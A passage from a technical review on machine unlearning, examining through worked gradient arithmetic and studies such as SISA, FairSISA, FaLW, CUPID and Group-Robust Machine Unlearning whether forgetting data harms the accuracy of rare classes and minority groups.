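The derivation holds for any small weight change v, whatever its source, as long as the loss is twice differentiable, so it also covers unlearning updates. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the first-order part to estimate how each step of an unlearning method affects a language model's performance.

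Take gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Let f be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set, r the average gradient on the retain set, λ the retain weight and η the step size. One step changes the weights by η(f − λr). To first order, a group with gradient a then sees

change in the group's loss ≈ η × (a·f − λ × a·r)

The first term is the damage from forgetting, which depends on how much the group's gradient overlaps with the forget set's. The second is the protection from the retain loss. Since r is an average, the group contributes its gradient multiplied by its share of the retain set. A small share therefore reduces the group's protection without reducing the damage.

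Suppose the retain set has two groups, with shares of 99% and 1%. Their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, so a small training step on one doesn't change the other's loss. Each gradient has a dot product of 0.2 with the forget gradient, and λ is 1. The majority's loss changes by 0.2 − 0.99 = −0.79 times the step size, and the minority's by 0.2 − 0.01 = +0.19 times the step size. The average change over the retain set is −0.78 times the step size, so the overall retain loss improves even though the minority's loss gets worse.

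If the forget gradient also has length 1, we can use the same arithmetic to work out how some possible remedies would perform. Each number is a change in loss divided by the step size, and a positive number in the last column means successful forgetting.

| Update | Majority | Minority | Retain average | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent alone | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +1.00 |
| Retain weight of 1 | −0.79 | +0.19 | −0.78 | +0.80 |
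| Retain weight of 20 | −19.60 | 0.00 | −19.40 | −3.00 |
| Retain weight of 1, groups sampled equally | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.80 |
| Ascent at right angles to the average retain gradient | −0.002 | +0.198 | 0.00 | +0.96 |

Raising the retain weight protects the minority only once the weight reaches 20, and at that weight the model gets better on the forget set instead of forgetting it. Sampling the two groups equally protects both without reducing forgetting.

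The last row corresponds to a method proposed in *GRU* (2025). In a test that removed 5% of the data, the forget update conflicted with the average retain gradient throughout unlearning. The method corrects the update so that it is at right angles to that average. In the example, this correction removes all of the average damage and only 1% of the minority's.

The minority's loss in this example is also avoidable. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when a small step cannot raise the forget loss by a required amount without also raising the retain loss. Let ρ be the required rise as a fraction of the largest rise that a step of the permitted length could achieve. Damage is unavoidable only if the cosine of the angle between the forget and retain gradients exceeds

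√(1 − ρ²)

If the engineer asks for half the possible forgetting, harm is unavoidable only when the cosine exceeds 0.87. Chen and colleagues apply this to the whole retain set, but the same geometry applies to one group's gradient. With a cosine of 0.2, harm to a group would be avoidable unless the engineer demanded more than 98% of the possible forgetting. A step at right angles to both groups' gradients would still achieve 96%. In the example, the minority suffers because the objective gives it a weight of 1%, not because forgetting requires it. Chen and colleagues also point out that a weighted sum of the two losses guarantees nothing about either.

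### How much the example leaves out

The example assumes that the groups have nothing in common, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the majority's and minority's gradients overlap by s instead of 0. The minority's loss then changes by 0.2 − (0.99s + 0.01), which is zero when s is about 0.19, so the harm disappears if learning about the majority helps the minority even that much. Groups of people in face photographs probably share much more than this, but speakers of unrelated languages may not.

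A second problem is that unlearning starts from a model that has finished training, so its average gradient over all the data, including the forget set, is near zero. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the retain gradient must be about 1/99 as long as the forget gradient and point the opposite way. At the first step, the retain loss therefore protects no group, and its small contribution to the update goes in the same direction as the ascent. Two retained groups also can't both have a positive overlap of 0.2, because their average overlap with the forget gradient must be slightly negative.

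At the first step of unlearning, if the forget set is small enough to ignore, the minority's gradient is 99 times the majority's and points the opposite way, as in the pruning case. Suppose the minority's gradient overlaps with the forget gradient by +0.99. The majority's overlap is then −0.01 and the average change is zero, so the average doesn't show the harm to the minority. This harm occurs only if the forgotten data resemble the minority. If they resemble the majority, the signs flip and the minority gains. The theory therefore predicts bigger swings for small groups at the start of unlearning, and harm only when the forget set is close to them.

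As unlearning moves the model away from the optimum, the retain gradient grows and the example becomes more relevant. Wang and colleagues measured something like this in Llama-2-7B, an older open language model, while it unlearned 5% of the invented authors in TOFU by gradient ascent alone. The estimated damage to retained data started near zero and was worst between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. They attribute the surge to the form of the loss. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the push on a word grows as its probability falls. NPO's shrinking multiplier reduces that push for every group at once. Wang and colleagues measured damage to the retained data as a whole, but computing the same dot product for each group would test the two-group account directly.

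First-order estimates also hold only for small changes. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recompute theirs at every step, and Chen and colleagues restrict each update to a small radius. The curvature term matters more over many steps, because doubling the weight change doubles the first-order term but quadruples the curvature term. Near an optimum the curvature is mostly upward, so this term nearly always adds to the loss. A higher loss does not necessarily mean more mistakes, however. A rise of 0.19 changes few predictions in a group that the model classifies confidently, but many in a group near the decision boundary.

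If a model fits its training data almost perfectly, every group's gradient on those data is close to zero, regardless of the group's size. The first-order account then explains little about the first steps of unlearning, and how the model came to fit its rare examples matters instead.

### Why rare cases depend on memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines memorisation of a training example by comparing many models trained with the example to many trained without it. The memorisation score is how much more often the models trained with the example label it correctly. A score near 1 means that a model gets the example right only if it was trained on it, and a score near 0 means that the rest of the data would have been enough.

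Feldman argues that data come from many subpopulations, such as bird photographs of a particular species, pose and background, and that the frequencies of these subpopulations have a long tail. In a data set of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of those single examples are outliers that will never recur. Others represent a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which will turn up again in use, so memorising the example helps the model with the rest of that subpopulation. A learner that sees only one example can't tell which kind it is. Because the second kind is common in total, Feldman concludes that the best strategy is to memorise them all, including the outliers.

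Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible subpopulations. The most common subpopulation is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. The best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 points higher.

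The added error also differs between groups. In another of Feldman's calculations, a large group supplies 50,000 examples and a small one 10,000, and each has 5,000 subpopulations. Capping the memorisation score at one half adds about 1.5 points of error for the large group and 3.5 for the small one. Variety within a group matters as well as its size. If two groups have 50,000 examples each, the cap adds 3.1 points for a group with 25,000 subpopulations, compared with about 1.5 for a group with 5,000.

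These calculations use a simplified model. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the idea on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6, a small but real difference. Pairs of training and test images gave more direct evidence. The networks' accuracy on 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, depended strongly on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of those test images, it depended strongly on just one training image.

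For unlearning, this establishes a deletion effect, in which even a model perfectly retrained without the one training image will do worse on similar test images. The loss may extend beyond similar images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised tail data also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Feldman's results alone do not establish a method effect, because they apply to learners that cannot memorise much. He uses that limit to explain the uneven harm from compression and privacy-preserving training. Unlearning does not limit memorisation in general, so it harms other rare data only if the model's memory of them is easy to damage by accident.

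The kind of rarity also matters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separates rare classes, unusual examples within a class, and noise. By Feldman's argument, a minority group becomes vulnerable if it is varied and thinly sampled, so that many of its members are the only examples of their kind. A minority group with thousands of similar photographs is not tail data in his sense.

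### Why memorised content may be fragile

A model's loss on a memorised example tends to curve sharply, meaning it rises steeply if the weights move in certain directions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) adds that these directions differ from one example to the next. Averaging over a whole data set mostly flattens them, while directions that many examples share stay curved. A direction that is vital to one memorised fact therefore looks flat and unimportant in the average.

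Suppose, for illustration, that the loss on one of 50,000 retained examples has a curvature of 1,000 along some direction, and the losses on the others have none. Moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction raises the example's loss by ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5, which is enough to wipe out the model's memory of it. The average retain loss rises by only 0.0001, so minimising that average does almost nothing to prevent the move.

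Merullo and colleagues tested the claim by removing the directions of low average curvature from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Before the removal, the model reproduced 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, and afterwards it reproduced 3.4%. It kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions whose answers were in a supplied text, 74–86% on recalling facts without such a text, and 66–74% on arithmetic. Accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, but accuracy on one of the rarest types, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78% relative to the original.

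The edit by Merullo and colleagues is good evidence that rare facts can be lost first. It is weaker evidence that ordinary unlearning would do the same, because they deliberately removed the directions where they expected to find memorised content. Their ranking of facts by frequency is also approximate and comes from an earlier model trained on different data. Other kinds of weight change can reverse the order, as when compressed models kept rare facts in PopQA better than popular ones. Which memories are fragile seems to depend on which weights a method changes.

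### Where the comparison breaks down

Compression doesn't target particular data, so its effect on any group is incidental, whereas the forget set determines the direction of an unlearning update. By the first-order formula, the groups at risk are those whose gradients overlap with the forget set's, whatever their size. Damage should therefore decrease as a group becomes less similar in meaning to the forget set. A large class that closely resembles the forgotten material may lose more than a rare class unrelated to it, which should be almost unaffected. For compression, the best predictors of damage were the severity of the procedure and the model's own uncertainty. If unlearning harmed rare groups far from the forget set as much as rare groups close to it, the compression account would fit better than the gradient-overlap account.

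Unlearning also differs from compression in using a retain set that someone chooses. Compressed models sometimes get further training too, but in unlearning the retain loss is usually the main safeguard for everything outside the forget set. In the formula, a group's protection depends on its share of the retain set, which need not match its share of the original training data. This is the most hopeful of the differences, because in the two-group example equal sampling turned the minority's loss into a gain without reducing forgetting. But a careless choice of retain set can also harm a group that was common in training. Someone who unlearns hazardous biology while retaining only English Wikipedia text gives Swahili no direct protection, so Swahili depends on whatever it shares with English. If this is right, changing the mix of the retain set while keeping the method and forget set fixed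 should change which groups lose.

The choice is hard because engineers usually can't go through all the data they want to keep. Wang and colleagues imitated this by leaving 400 retained questions out of the unlearning procedure. Equal sampling also requires knowing the groups in advance, and nobody can list every subpopulation that appears only once in the data.

The third difference is that the minority may itself be the target of unlearning, which has no counterpart in compression. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) notes that deletion requests are often not random. If some members of a small group ask for deletion and the others stay, the forget gradient will look much like the gradient of the members who remain. In the two-group example, if these two gradients are identical and the retain weight is 1,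 the loss rises by 0.99 on both the forgotten members and those who remain. Equal sampling cuts both rises to 0.5, so it protects the group only by forgetting less. Chen and colleagues' condition gives the same answer, since a cosine of 1 exceeds the threshold for any amount of forgetting. Some of that harm would be a deletion effect, and by Feldman's argument a thinly sampled group loses more with each deleted example.

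Allouah and colleagues found a further problem with unlearning unusual data, at least in theory. When the forget set resembles the retain set, a simple procedure can delete a constant fraction of the data while keeping the error within a fixed limit. It continues training on the remaining data, then adds a little random noise to the weights. When the forget set is very different, standard approaches can need more computation than retraining from scratch, even to remove a single example. Their new algorithm avoids this, but it must be used from the original training onwards. The proofs assume a loss with one global minimum, which deep networks do not have. If something similar holds for deep networks, a company that uses a fixed amount of computation for each request would match retraining least closely when the people whose data it removes are unusual.

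Theory can also miss the harm because of how it defines success. When the forgotten data are unusual, Allouah and colleagues measure the unlearned model's error on the population from which the *retained* data come. This is reasonable if the forgotten data were corrupt. But if they came from a minority group, this measure leaves that group out of the population the model is meant to serve, so it doesn't count errors on members who never asked for deletion.

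## Do rare classes and small groups lose accuracy when a classifier unlearns?

Classifiers are the easiest models to check for this kind of harm, because every test example has a label and researchers can count mistakes by class. In the clearest case, which involves exact unlearning, the engineer retrains, but each model gets only a small share of the data. The gradient account does not cover this case, because the engineer does not adjust a finished model to bring it closer to the retrained one.

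### A class of 50 split twenty ways

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). An engineer splits the training data at random into shards of about equal size and trains a separate model on each. A new example gets the label the models predict most often. When someone withdraws a record, the engineer retrains only the model whose shard held it. The engineer also adds each shard to training one slice at a time and saves the weights after each slice, so retraining can restart from the last save before the withdrawn record was added. With 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data.

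If a class has 50 training examples, splitting them over 20 shards leaves each model 2.5 on average, while a class of 5,000 still leaves each model 250. Random splitting also spreads the 50 examples unevenly. Each shard has a 7.7% chance (0.95 to the power of 50) of receiving none of them, so typically one or two of the 20 models will get no examples of the class, and about four more will get only one.

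Voting can make this worse. Suppose each of 20 models recognises members of the rare class 40% of the time and otherwise votes for one similar-looking common class. If the models err independently, the rare class gets a majority of at least 11 votes only 13% of the time. If each model is right 60% of the time, that figure rises to 76%. Voting therefore raises accuracy on classes that most of the models already get right and lowers it on the rest. Real models trained on similar data share many mistakes, which weakens both effects.

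Splitting the data more carefully doesn't help much. Dividing the 50 examples evenly gives each model only two or three. If all 50 go in one shard, that shard's model recognizes the class reasonably well, but the other 19 models outvote it.

*Machine Unlearning* reported that SISA lost more accuracy on complex tasks such as ImageNet, and that the loss grew as each shard held fewer examples per class. Koch and Soll (2023) concluded in *No Matter How You Slice It* that SISA harms minority classes, meaning rare labels rather than minority groups of people. The arithmetic is similar, though, for any group that the model has to learn from that group's own examples. The overall accuracy loss can also be large. In *SAFE Machine Unlearning* (2023), a rival method that chooses more carefully which data to put together beat SISA by as much as 10–30% in test accuracy with 64 or more shards, but the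 comparison does not break down results by class.

SISA can harm rare classes even though it is exact. Its guarantee is relative to *the same sharded system* retrained without the deleted record, and against that reference the method effect is zero for every class. Against a single model retrained on all the remaining data, the effect can be strongly negative for a rare class. This harm is present before anyone requests a deletion.

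### Sharding and toxic-comment filters

Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023), in *FairSISA*, tested whether sharding also makes a text classifier less fair. They trained language models to label posts as toxic or not, using HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. They compared one ordinary model with SISA systems of 3, 5 and 7 shards. To measure fairness, they compared results for posts that mention religion and posts that don't, and did the same for race.

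The fairness measure was equalised odds, which is met when the classifier catches the same share of toxic posts in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. A filter that flags 20% of harmless posts about religion and 10% of other harmless posts fails the second requirement. Unlike the demographic parity gap, equalised odds needs correct labels, and it doesn't penalise a filter merely because one group's posts are more often toxic.

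Accuracy fell as the number of shards rose, but the fairness results were more erratic. With 3 shards, BERT was consistently less fair on religion than the single model, and sharding also made DistilGPT2, a small text generator adapted for this task, less fair on race. But the fairness violation did not grow steadily with the number of shards, as it should if having less data per shard were the whole cause. The groups were also not especially small. Kadhe and colleagues had merged finer categories such as "Hindu" into "any religion" because most of them had little data and they overlapped heavily. The experiment therefore supports the claim that sharding can harm fairness, but it doesn't test whether the smallest groups are harmed most.

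Their three repairs change only the models' outputs. All three build on an earlier technique by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, which sets a probability of answering "toxic" for each of the four combinations of predicted label and group. A linear program finds the four probabilities that give the fewest mistakes while satisfying equalised odds. With SISA, the first repair applies this technique after the models vote, and the second applies it to each model before the vote. The third replaces the vote with a probability of answering "toxic" for every possible pattern of votes in each group.

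Correcting each model before the vote generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and correcting after the vote gave the worst. The third option usually had the highest accuracy, with moderate fairness. Kadhe and colleagues proved that it is the most accurate way to satisfy equalised odds using only the models' votes and group membership. But it scales poorly, because seven shards require 256 probabilities and 20 would require about two million, and 20,000 posts are too few to estimate how reliable each pattern of votes is. None of the repairs adds examples of a group that is scarce in a model's training data.

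### Too much forgetting and too little

Approximate methods keep one model and change its weights, so they avoid the problem of thin shards. Researchers usually test them by deleting a random sample, which takes about the same share from every class. But real requests can be lopsided, as when someone closes a shopping account and withdraws data concentrated in a few categories.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, studied forget sets drawn unevenly across classes. In their main analysis, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally large classes, and then removed 30% of the training images. They made the number removed from the k-th class proportional to 1/k^γ. If γ is 0, every class loses the same number of images, and larger values concentrate the deletions in a few "head" classes. Their "tail" classes are the ones with few images *to forget*, so they keep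 nearly all their training data and are not rare in the usual sense.

For each forgotten image, Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the unlearned model and a retrained model assigned to the correct label. A clearly lower probability from the unlearned model counts as over-forgetting, and a clearly higher one as under-forgetting. They applied this comparison mainly to SalUn, a widely used method that changes only the half of the weights most strongly tied to the forget set. With equal deletions, the SalUn model correctly classified 56.9% of the forgotten images and the retrained model 59.1%, so SalUn had forgotten slightly too much. When γ was 2, the SalUn model correctly classified 4.8% and the retrained model 1.8%, so on average SalUn had forgotten too little.

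The second average conceals opposite errors. SalUn forgot too little in the head classes and too much in the tail classes. Yu and colleagues plotted its results by class and gave exact figures only for their own method, which they designed to reduce the problem. FaLW gives each forgotten image its own weight in the forget loss:

weight = 1 + sign(z) × tanh(|z|)^(1/B)

Here z is how many standard deviations the model's confidence in the image's correct label is above or below its usual confidence on unseen images of the same class. The weight rises towards 2 when confidence is still unusually high, which increases the pressure to forget, and drops towards 0 when confidence is unusually low, which stops it. B is larger for classes with fewer images to forget, which makes the weight respond more sharply to z, but the effect is mild. When confidence is one standard deviation too low, the weight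 is 0.24 if B is 1, and about 0.18 in a class with a tenth of the average number of deletions.

The table shows the unlearned model's accuracy on forgotten images minus the retrained model's, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean over-forgetting.

| γ | Version of FaLW | All forgotten images | Head classes | Middle classes | Tail classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Without B | +0.18 | +0.51 | −9.98 | −12.19 |
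| 1.5 | With B | +0.20 | +0.69 | −8.04 | −9.46 |
| 2 | Without B | +1.08 | +1.22 | −12.56 | −18.76 |
| 2 | With B | +1.14 | +1.33 | −10.71 | −13.04 |

In the first row, the overall gap is only a fifth of a point, but the gap in the tail classes is 12 points. The tail barely affects the average because it supplies so few of the forgotten images. Judging by how little the average moves, the middle and tail classes together made up roughly 3–6% of the forget set when γ was 1.5 and 1–2% when it was 2. With 15,000 images deleted, 1–2% is a few hundred at most, so the exact size of the tail gaps is uncertain, though their direction is the same in all four rows.

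These gaps are measured against a retrained model, so they are caused by the unlearning method and not by the loss of the data. A retrained model still classifies many of the forgotten tail images correctly, because it has learned from hundreds of similar ones. The unlearned model does worse on them than deletion requires. A person who withdraws one photograph could therefore get worse results than someone whose photograph was never in the training data.

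The effect on the other images in those classes is less clear, because all the figures by class are for the forgotten images. Across all test images, the unlearned models were more accurate than the retrained one. When γ was 2, test accuracy was 50.3% for SalUn, 50.0% for FaLW and 47.1% for the retrained model, probably because SalUn and FaLW had kept some knowledge of the head classes.

In the same figures, deleting the data had a much larger effect. With the same number of images deleted, the retrained model's test accuracy was 59.7% when the deletions were spread evenly and 47.1% when they were most concentrated. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the worst-hit classes had probably lost nearly all of theirs. The retrained model's retain accuracy stayed above 99.9% throughout, so a company that checked only that number would miss the loss of whole classes.

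FaLW is also harder to use for rare classes because it estimates normal confidence from held-out images of each class, and a class with only 50 examples has few to hold out. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the need for extra data is FaLW's main limitation.

### Waterbirds on land

A class can also contain a rare subgroup. In the Waterbirds data set, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, call the typical images bias-aligned and the exceptions, such as a waterbird on land, bias-conflicting. They trained classifiers on Waterbirds and two similar data sets, BAR (which links human actions to places) and Biased NICO++ (which links animals to settings), and had each one unlearn a whole class.

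Using gradient ascent alone, the classifiers forgot the exceptions far more thoroughly than the typical images. These are the percentages of training images from the forgotten class that they still labelled correctly:

| Data set | Typical images | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.4% | 7.2% |
| BAR | 58.9% | 2.3% |
| Biased NICO++ | 22.4% | 7.3% |

(Kwon and colleagues published the higher accuracy and the gap. The higher one must belong to the typical images, because it nearly equals the average for a class that consists almost entirely of them. They call this higher figure "worst-group accuracy", since for a class that should be gone the best-remembered group is the worst failure. Elsewhere the term means the lowest accuracy.)

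This fits the argument about sharp curvature. Kwon and colleagues measured how much each image's loss rises after a small step along its own gradient. The rise was close to zero for typical images but ranged much higher for unusual ones. A change in the weights that barely affects a typical waterbird can therefore be enough to make the model misclassify an unusual one.

Kwon and colleagues also report an apparently opposite effect. During unlearning, loss on the exceptions fell sharply and accuracy on them rose, even though they belonged to the class the model was supposed to forget. The model probably lost the shortcut first. Gradient ascent on waterbird pictures that nearly all show water weakens the link between water and "waterbird". Waterbirds on land had been hard to classify because the model relied on the background, so weakening that link helps. To support this explanation, they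 trained a simple classifier to predict the background from the model's internal features. It did much worse after unlearning, so the features had lost information about the background.

It is hard to tell how large the rise was, because Kwon and colleagues give no figure for it. Accuracy on the exceptions was 2–7% by the end of unlearning with gradient ascent, which suggests that the rise was brief or started from very little. The rise also isn't evidence that unlearning benefits small groups in general, because higher accuracy on a class that the model is supposed to forget is a failure of unlearning. The more relevant test would be on classes that the model should keep, where dropping a shortcut might help unusual members and sharp curvature might hurt them. Kwon and colleagues report retain accuracy only as an average. For Waterbirds, that average is almost uninformative, because the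 data set has two classes and a model retrained without one of them can only predict the other.

The paper's own method, CUPID, treats the sharpest 5% of the forget set as a rough stand-in for the exceptions. It then finds the weights those images depend on by scoring each weight as half its square times the curvature, an old rule for deciding which weights to keep when pruning. It directs the forgetting at those weights and handles the rest separately. On balanced test images, CUPID left 4–8% accuracy on the forgotten class, compared with 23–30% for gradient ascent. It also lost some accuracy on the other classes. On BAR, retain accuracy was 88.2%, against 93.8% for the retrained model, and nobody knows which images account for the difference.

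### Removing "young woman" from a four-way choice

Haruna and colleagues studied whether forgetting one group harms another. They gave CLIP four labels, young woman, young man, old woman and old man, and made it forget the first. In three versions of CLIP, accuracy on old women then rose by about 60 to 71 points. They call this bias redistribution and describe it as a loss of fairness.

CLIP converts each photograph and each label into a list of numbers, and picks the label whose list is most similar to the photograph's. Haruna and colleagues tried three edits. *Prompt erasure* sets the list for "young woman" to zero, so CLIP never picks that label. *Prompt reweighting* does the same, but first mixes some of the "young woman" list into the other three labels' lists, mostly the most similar ones. The *refusal vector* edit keeps all four labels. It finds the direction from the average photograph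 of the other groups to the average photograph of a young woman, and removes that direction from every photograph's and label's list. None of the edits deletes training data or changes CLIP's weights.

Their published changes, averages and gaps are enough to work out each group's accuracy. For the version called ViT-B/32, they are:

| Group | Test images | Original | Prompt erasure | Prompt reweighting | Refusal vector |
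|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women (to forget) | 10,331 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Young men | 4,783 | 92.4% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 62.6% |
| Old women | 1,916 | 25.8% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| Old men | 2,932 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 74.2% | 11.0% |

The original classifier got three-quarters of the old women wrong, probably by calling most of them young. With "young woman" gone, only one label for women remains, and nearly all the old women get it. This gain follows from the set-up, because removing a label changes the answer only for photographs that had received it. A photograph from another group that had the right label keeps it, and one that had been labelled "young woman" may now get the right label. Prompt erasure therefore cannot lower the accuracy of any remaining group, and it did not do so in any of the three versions of CLIP.

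Haruna and colleagues nevertheless give it a redistribution score of 24. The score is the average size of the change in accuracy over the remaining groups, ignoring whether the change is up or down:

(0.88 + 71.19 + 0.03) / 3 = 24.03

All three changes are gains. Their parity gap has a similar defect, because it counts the forgotten group at 0%.

For this model, the refusal vector has the best redistribution score, 21.5, and the narrowest parity gap, but it also did the most harm. Accuracy fell by 30 points for young men and 34 for old men, while the classifier still recognised most young women. The lowest accuracy among the three remaining groups fell from 25.8% to 11.0%. It rose to 45.4% under prompt erasure and to 74.2% under prompt reweighting. Those two edits achieved complete forgetting and, by that measure, also left the remaining groups better off, so the data don't support the conclusion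 that complete forgetting must reduce fairness.

In the study, prompt reweighting lowered accuracy on young men by 14, 19 and 26 points in the three versions of CLIP, because mixing the lists shifts the boundaries between the remaining labels. The refusal vector mostly reduced accuracy on men, although old women resemble young women more closely, which doesn't fit the idea that damage falls on the groups nearest the forget set. A likely explanation is that 80% of the other photographs show men, so the removed direction largely separates women from men, and removing it made men harder to tell apart from women. Accuracy on old women also had little room to fall, since guessing among four labels gives 25%.

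Haruna and colleagues tested only the removal of the largest group, and they leave open whether methods that retrain weights by gradient steps would behave similarly. Their evidence still supports a narrower claim than their headline. A remaining group can lose a quarter of its accuracy when a ready-made classifier is edited, even while the average improves, but the large rise for old women is not an example of this.

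### Unlearning as a way to reduce bias

If the effect on a group depends on what the model forgets, forgetting the right data should be able to help that group. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* tested this by removing data from which a model can learn a misleading association. In one experiment, Sai Siddhartha Chary Aylapuram and colleagues pasted a small red square onto half of the bird pictures in CIFAR-10's training set, so that a classifier could learn to recognize birds by the square. They then made it forget the marked birds. In another, they tried to stop a classifier from associating gender with smiling in CelebA, where the training data contain about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men. A third experiment used pictures of 200 bird species, some of which appear mostly at a distance.

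The demographic parity gap fell by up to 30% for the marked birds, 97% for smiling and 95% for distance, and the team reports little loss of accuracy. The first-order formula allows for this, because gradient ascent lowers a group's loss when the gradient of the forgotten data is opposed to the group's own gradient. Pictures that teach a shortcut have such a gradient relative to the people or objects that the classifier misjudges because of the shortcut.

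These percentages are relative, so they don't show the size of the original gaps. A 97% cut could take a gap from 20 points to 0.6 or from 1 point to 0.03. Parity can also improve because a model gets worse, as it did for CLIP under the refusal vector. In the distance experiment, the forget set was every training picture in the most distant third, and the team judged the unlearning by accuracy on that set. Poorer recognition of distant birds could therefore count as a success, although another study might treat distant birds as the group to protect.

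Even so, the result shows that unlearning doesn't have to widen disparities. An engineer who unlearns to reduce bias can choose the forget set, but a company that honours deletion requests must forget whatever data people ask it to delete. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* reports that when the requests come mostly from one group, the model performs worse on that group.

### Comparisons with a retrained model

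Yu and colleagues made the most informative use of a retrained model, because their comparison isolates the effect of the unlearning method in each set of classes, though only on forgotten images. Kwon and colleagues also retrained, but a model that has never seen a class scores 0% on both typical and unusual members of that class, so their comparison measures incomplete forgetting rather than side damage. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* includes retraining as one of its methods, so readers can check whether an approximate method reduces bias more than removing the data would.

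*Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) proposes an unlearning method that aims to match retraining in fairness as well as accuracy, and proves that the unlearned model is statistically close to the retrained one and keeps equalised odds. In tests with random deletions, and with deletions from minority and majority groups, the method came close to retraining in both accuracy and fairness. The retrained model in these tests had a fairness requirement in its training objective. A method that approximates an ordinary retrained model would reproduce whatever disparities retraining produces.

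Kadhe and colleagues deleted no data. They compared sharded systems with a single model trained on the same data, so any harm they measured came from preparing for deletion. Haruna and colleagues had no retrained model to compare against.

For approximate methods, none of these experiments compares a rare class's accuracy on *new* examples under the original, retrained and unlearned models, which is the most important comparison for judging harm to that class. The firmest evidence that rare classes lose accuracy therefore concerns SISA, where the loss comes from splitting the data, so a better unlearning step would not remove it.

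## What happens when deletion requests come mostly from one group?

Researchers have measured how accurate the original, retrained and unlearned models are on new examples from a small group in one situation, when most of the deleted data come from that group. Even a model retrained from scratch can then be less accurate for that group, because much of its data is gone. How much this matters in practice depends on who asks for deletion.

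### Who asks to be forgotten

Most of the evidence comes from search engines. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links, and in 2018 the GDPR extended the right to every organisation that controls personal data (*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, 2026). *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3.2 million web addresses that people had asked Google to drop from search results on their names. There were 502,000 requesters, according to the study's slides, and 1,000 of them (0.2%) made 16% of the requests. About 17% of the removals concerned the requester's legal history, such as a crime.

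*Three years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2018), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that many of the most frequent requesters were law firms and reputation-management services. Minors made up 5% of requesters. France, Germany and the United Kingdom accounted for 51% of the addresses, but they had about two-fifths of the EU's population at the time, so the skew by country is modest.

None of these figures shows whether requesters are richer or better educated than other people. Papers on unlearning often say that they are, but the evidence is thin. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* credits the finding to Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), but they assumed it in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, citing a 2001 article on business planning in fast-growing family firms and a 2019 Eurobarometer survey. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) cites studies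 of how much different people value their privacy, but people who value privacy don't necessarily send deletion requests.

Search delisting is also a weak stand-in for deletion from a model. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) explains that Google removes a result only from searches for the person's name. The article stays online, where a company can still collect it as training data. People who ask Google to hide an old news story may also have little in common with people who close a shopping account.

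Not every request leads to a deletion. Under the GDPR, a request has to meet one of six conditions and avoid five exemptions. In the three-year data, Google granted between 23% and 52% of requests depending on the country, and between 3% and 100% depending on the kind of information. The make-up of a forget set would therefore depend on the rules as well as on who makes the requests. The experiments on skewed deletion assume a skew, usually an extreme one, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is.

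### Deleting nine-tenths of one group

In *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning*, Thomas De Min and colleagues trained image classifiers and then removed 10%, 50% or 90% of one group's training images. They defined each group by a label and an attribute. In CelebA, the classifier predicted blond hair, and the group was blond men, about 0.8% of the training images. In Waterbirds, the group was waterbirds on land, which made up 56 of 4,795 images. In FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the classifier predicted age, and the group was Black people aged 20 to 29, one of the larger groups in the data. The team ran each experiment three times and measured accuracy on new images of the same group.

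This is what retraining from scratch did after they deleted 90% of a group:

| Group | Overall accuracy, original | Overall accuracy, retrained | Group accuracy, original | Group accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 95.9% | 95.9% | 41.1% | 25.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 86.5% | 84.3% | 55.9% | 41.7% |
| Black people aged 20–29 | 56.6% | 56.0% | 69.0% | 37.1% |

These losses come entirely from deleting the data, not from any unlearning algorithm, and the first and third barely show up in overall accuracy. Smaller deletions did much less damage. Removing 10% of a group lowered its accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.6 points.

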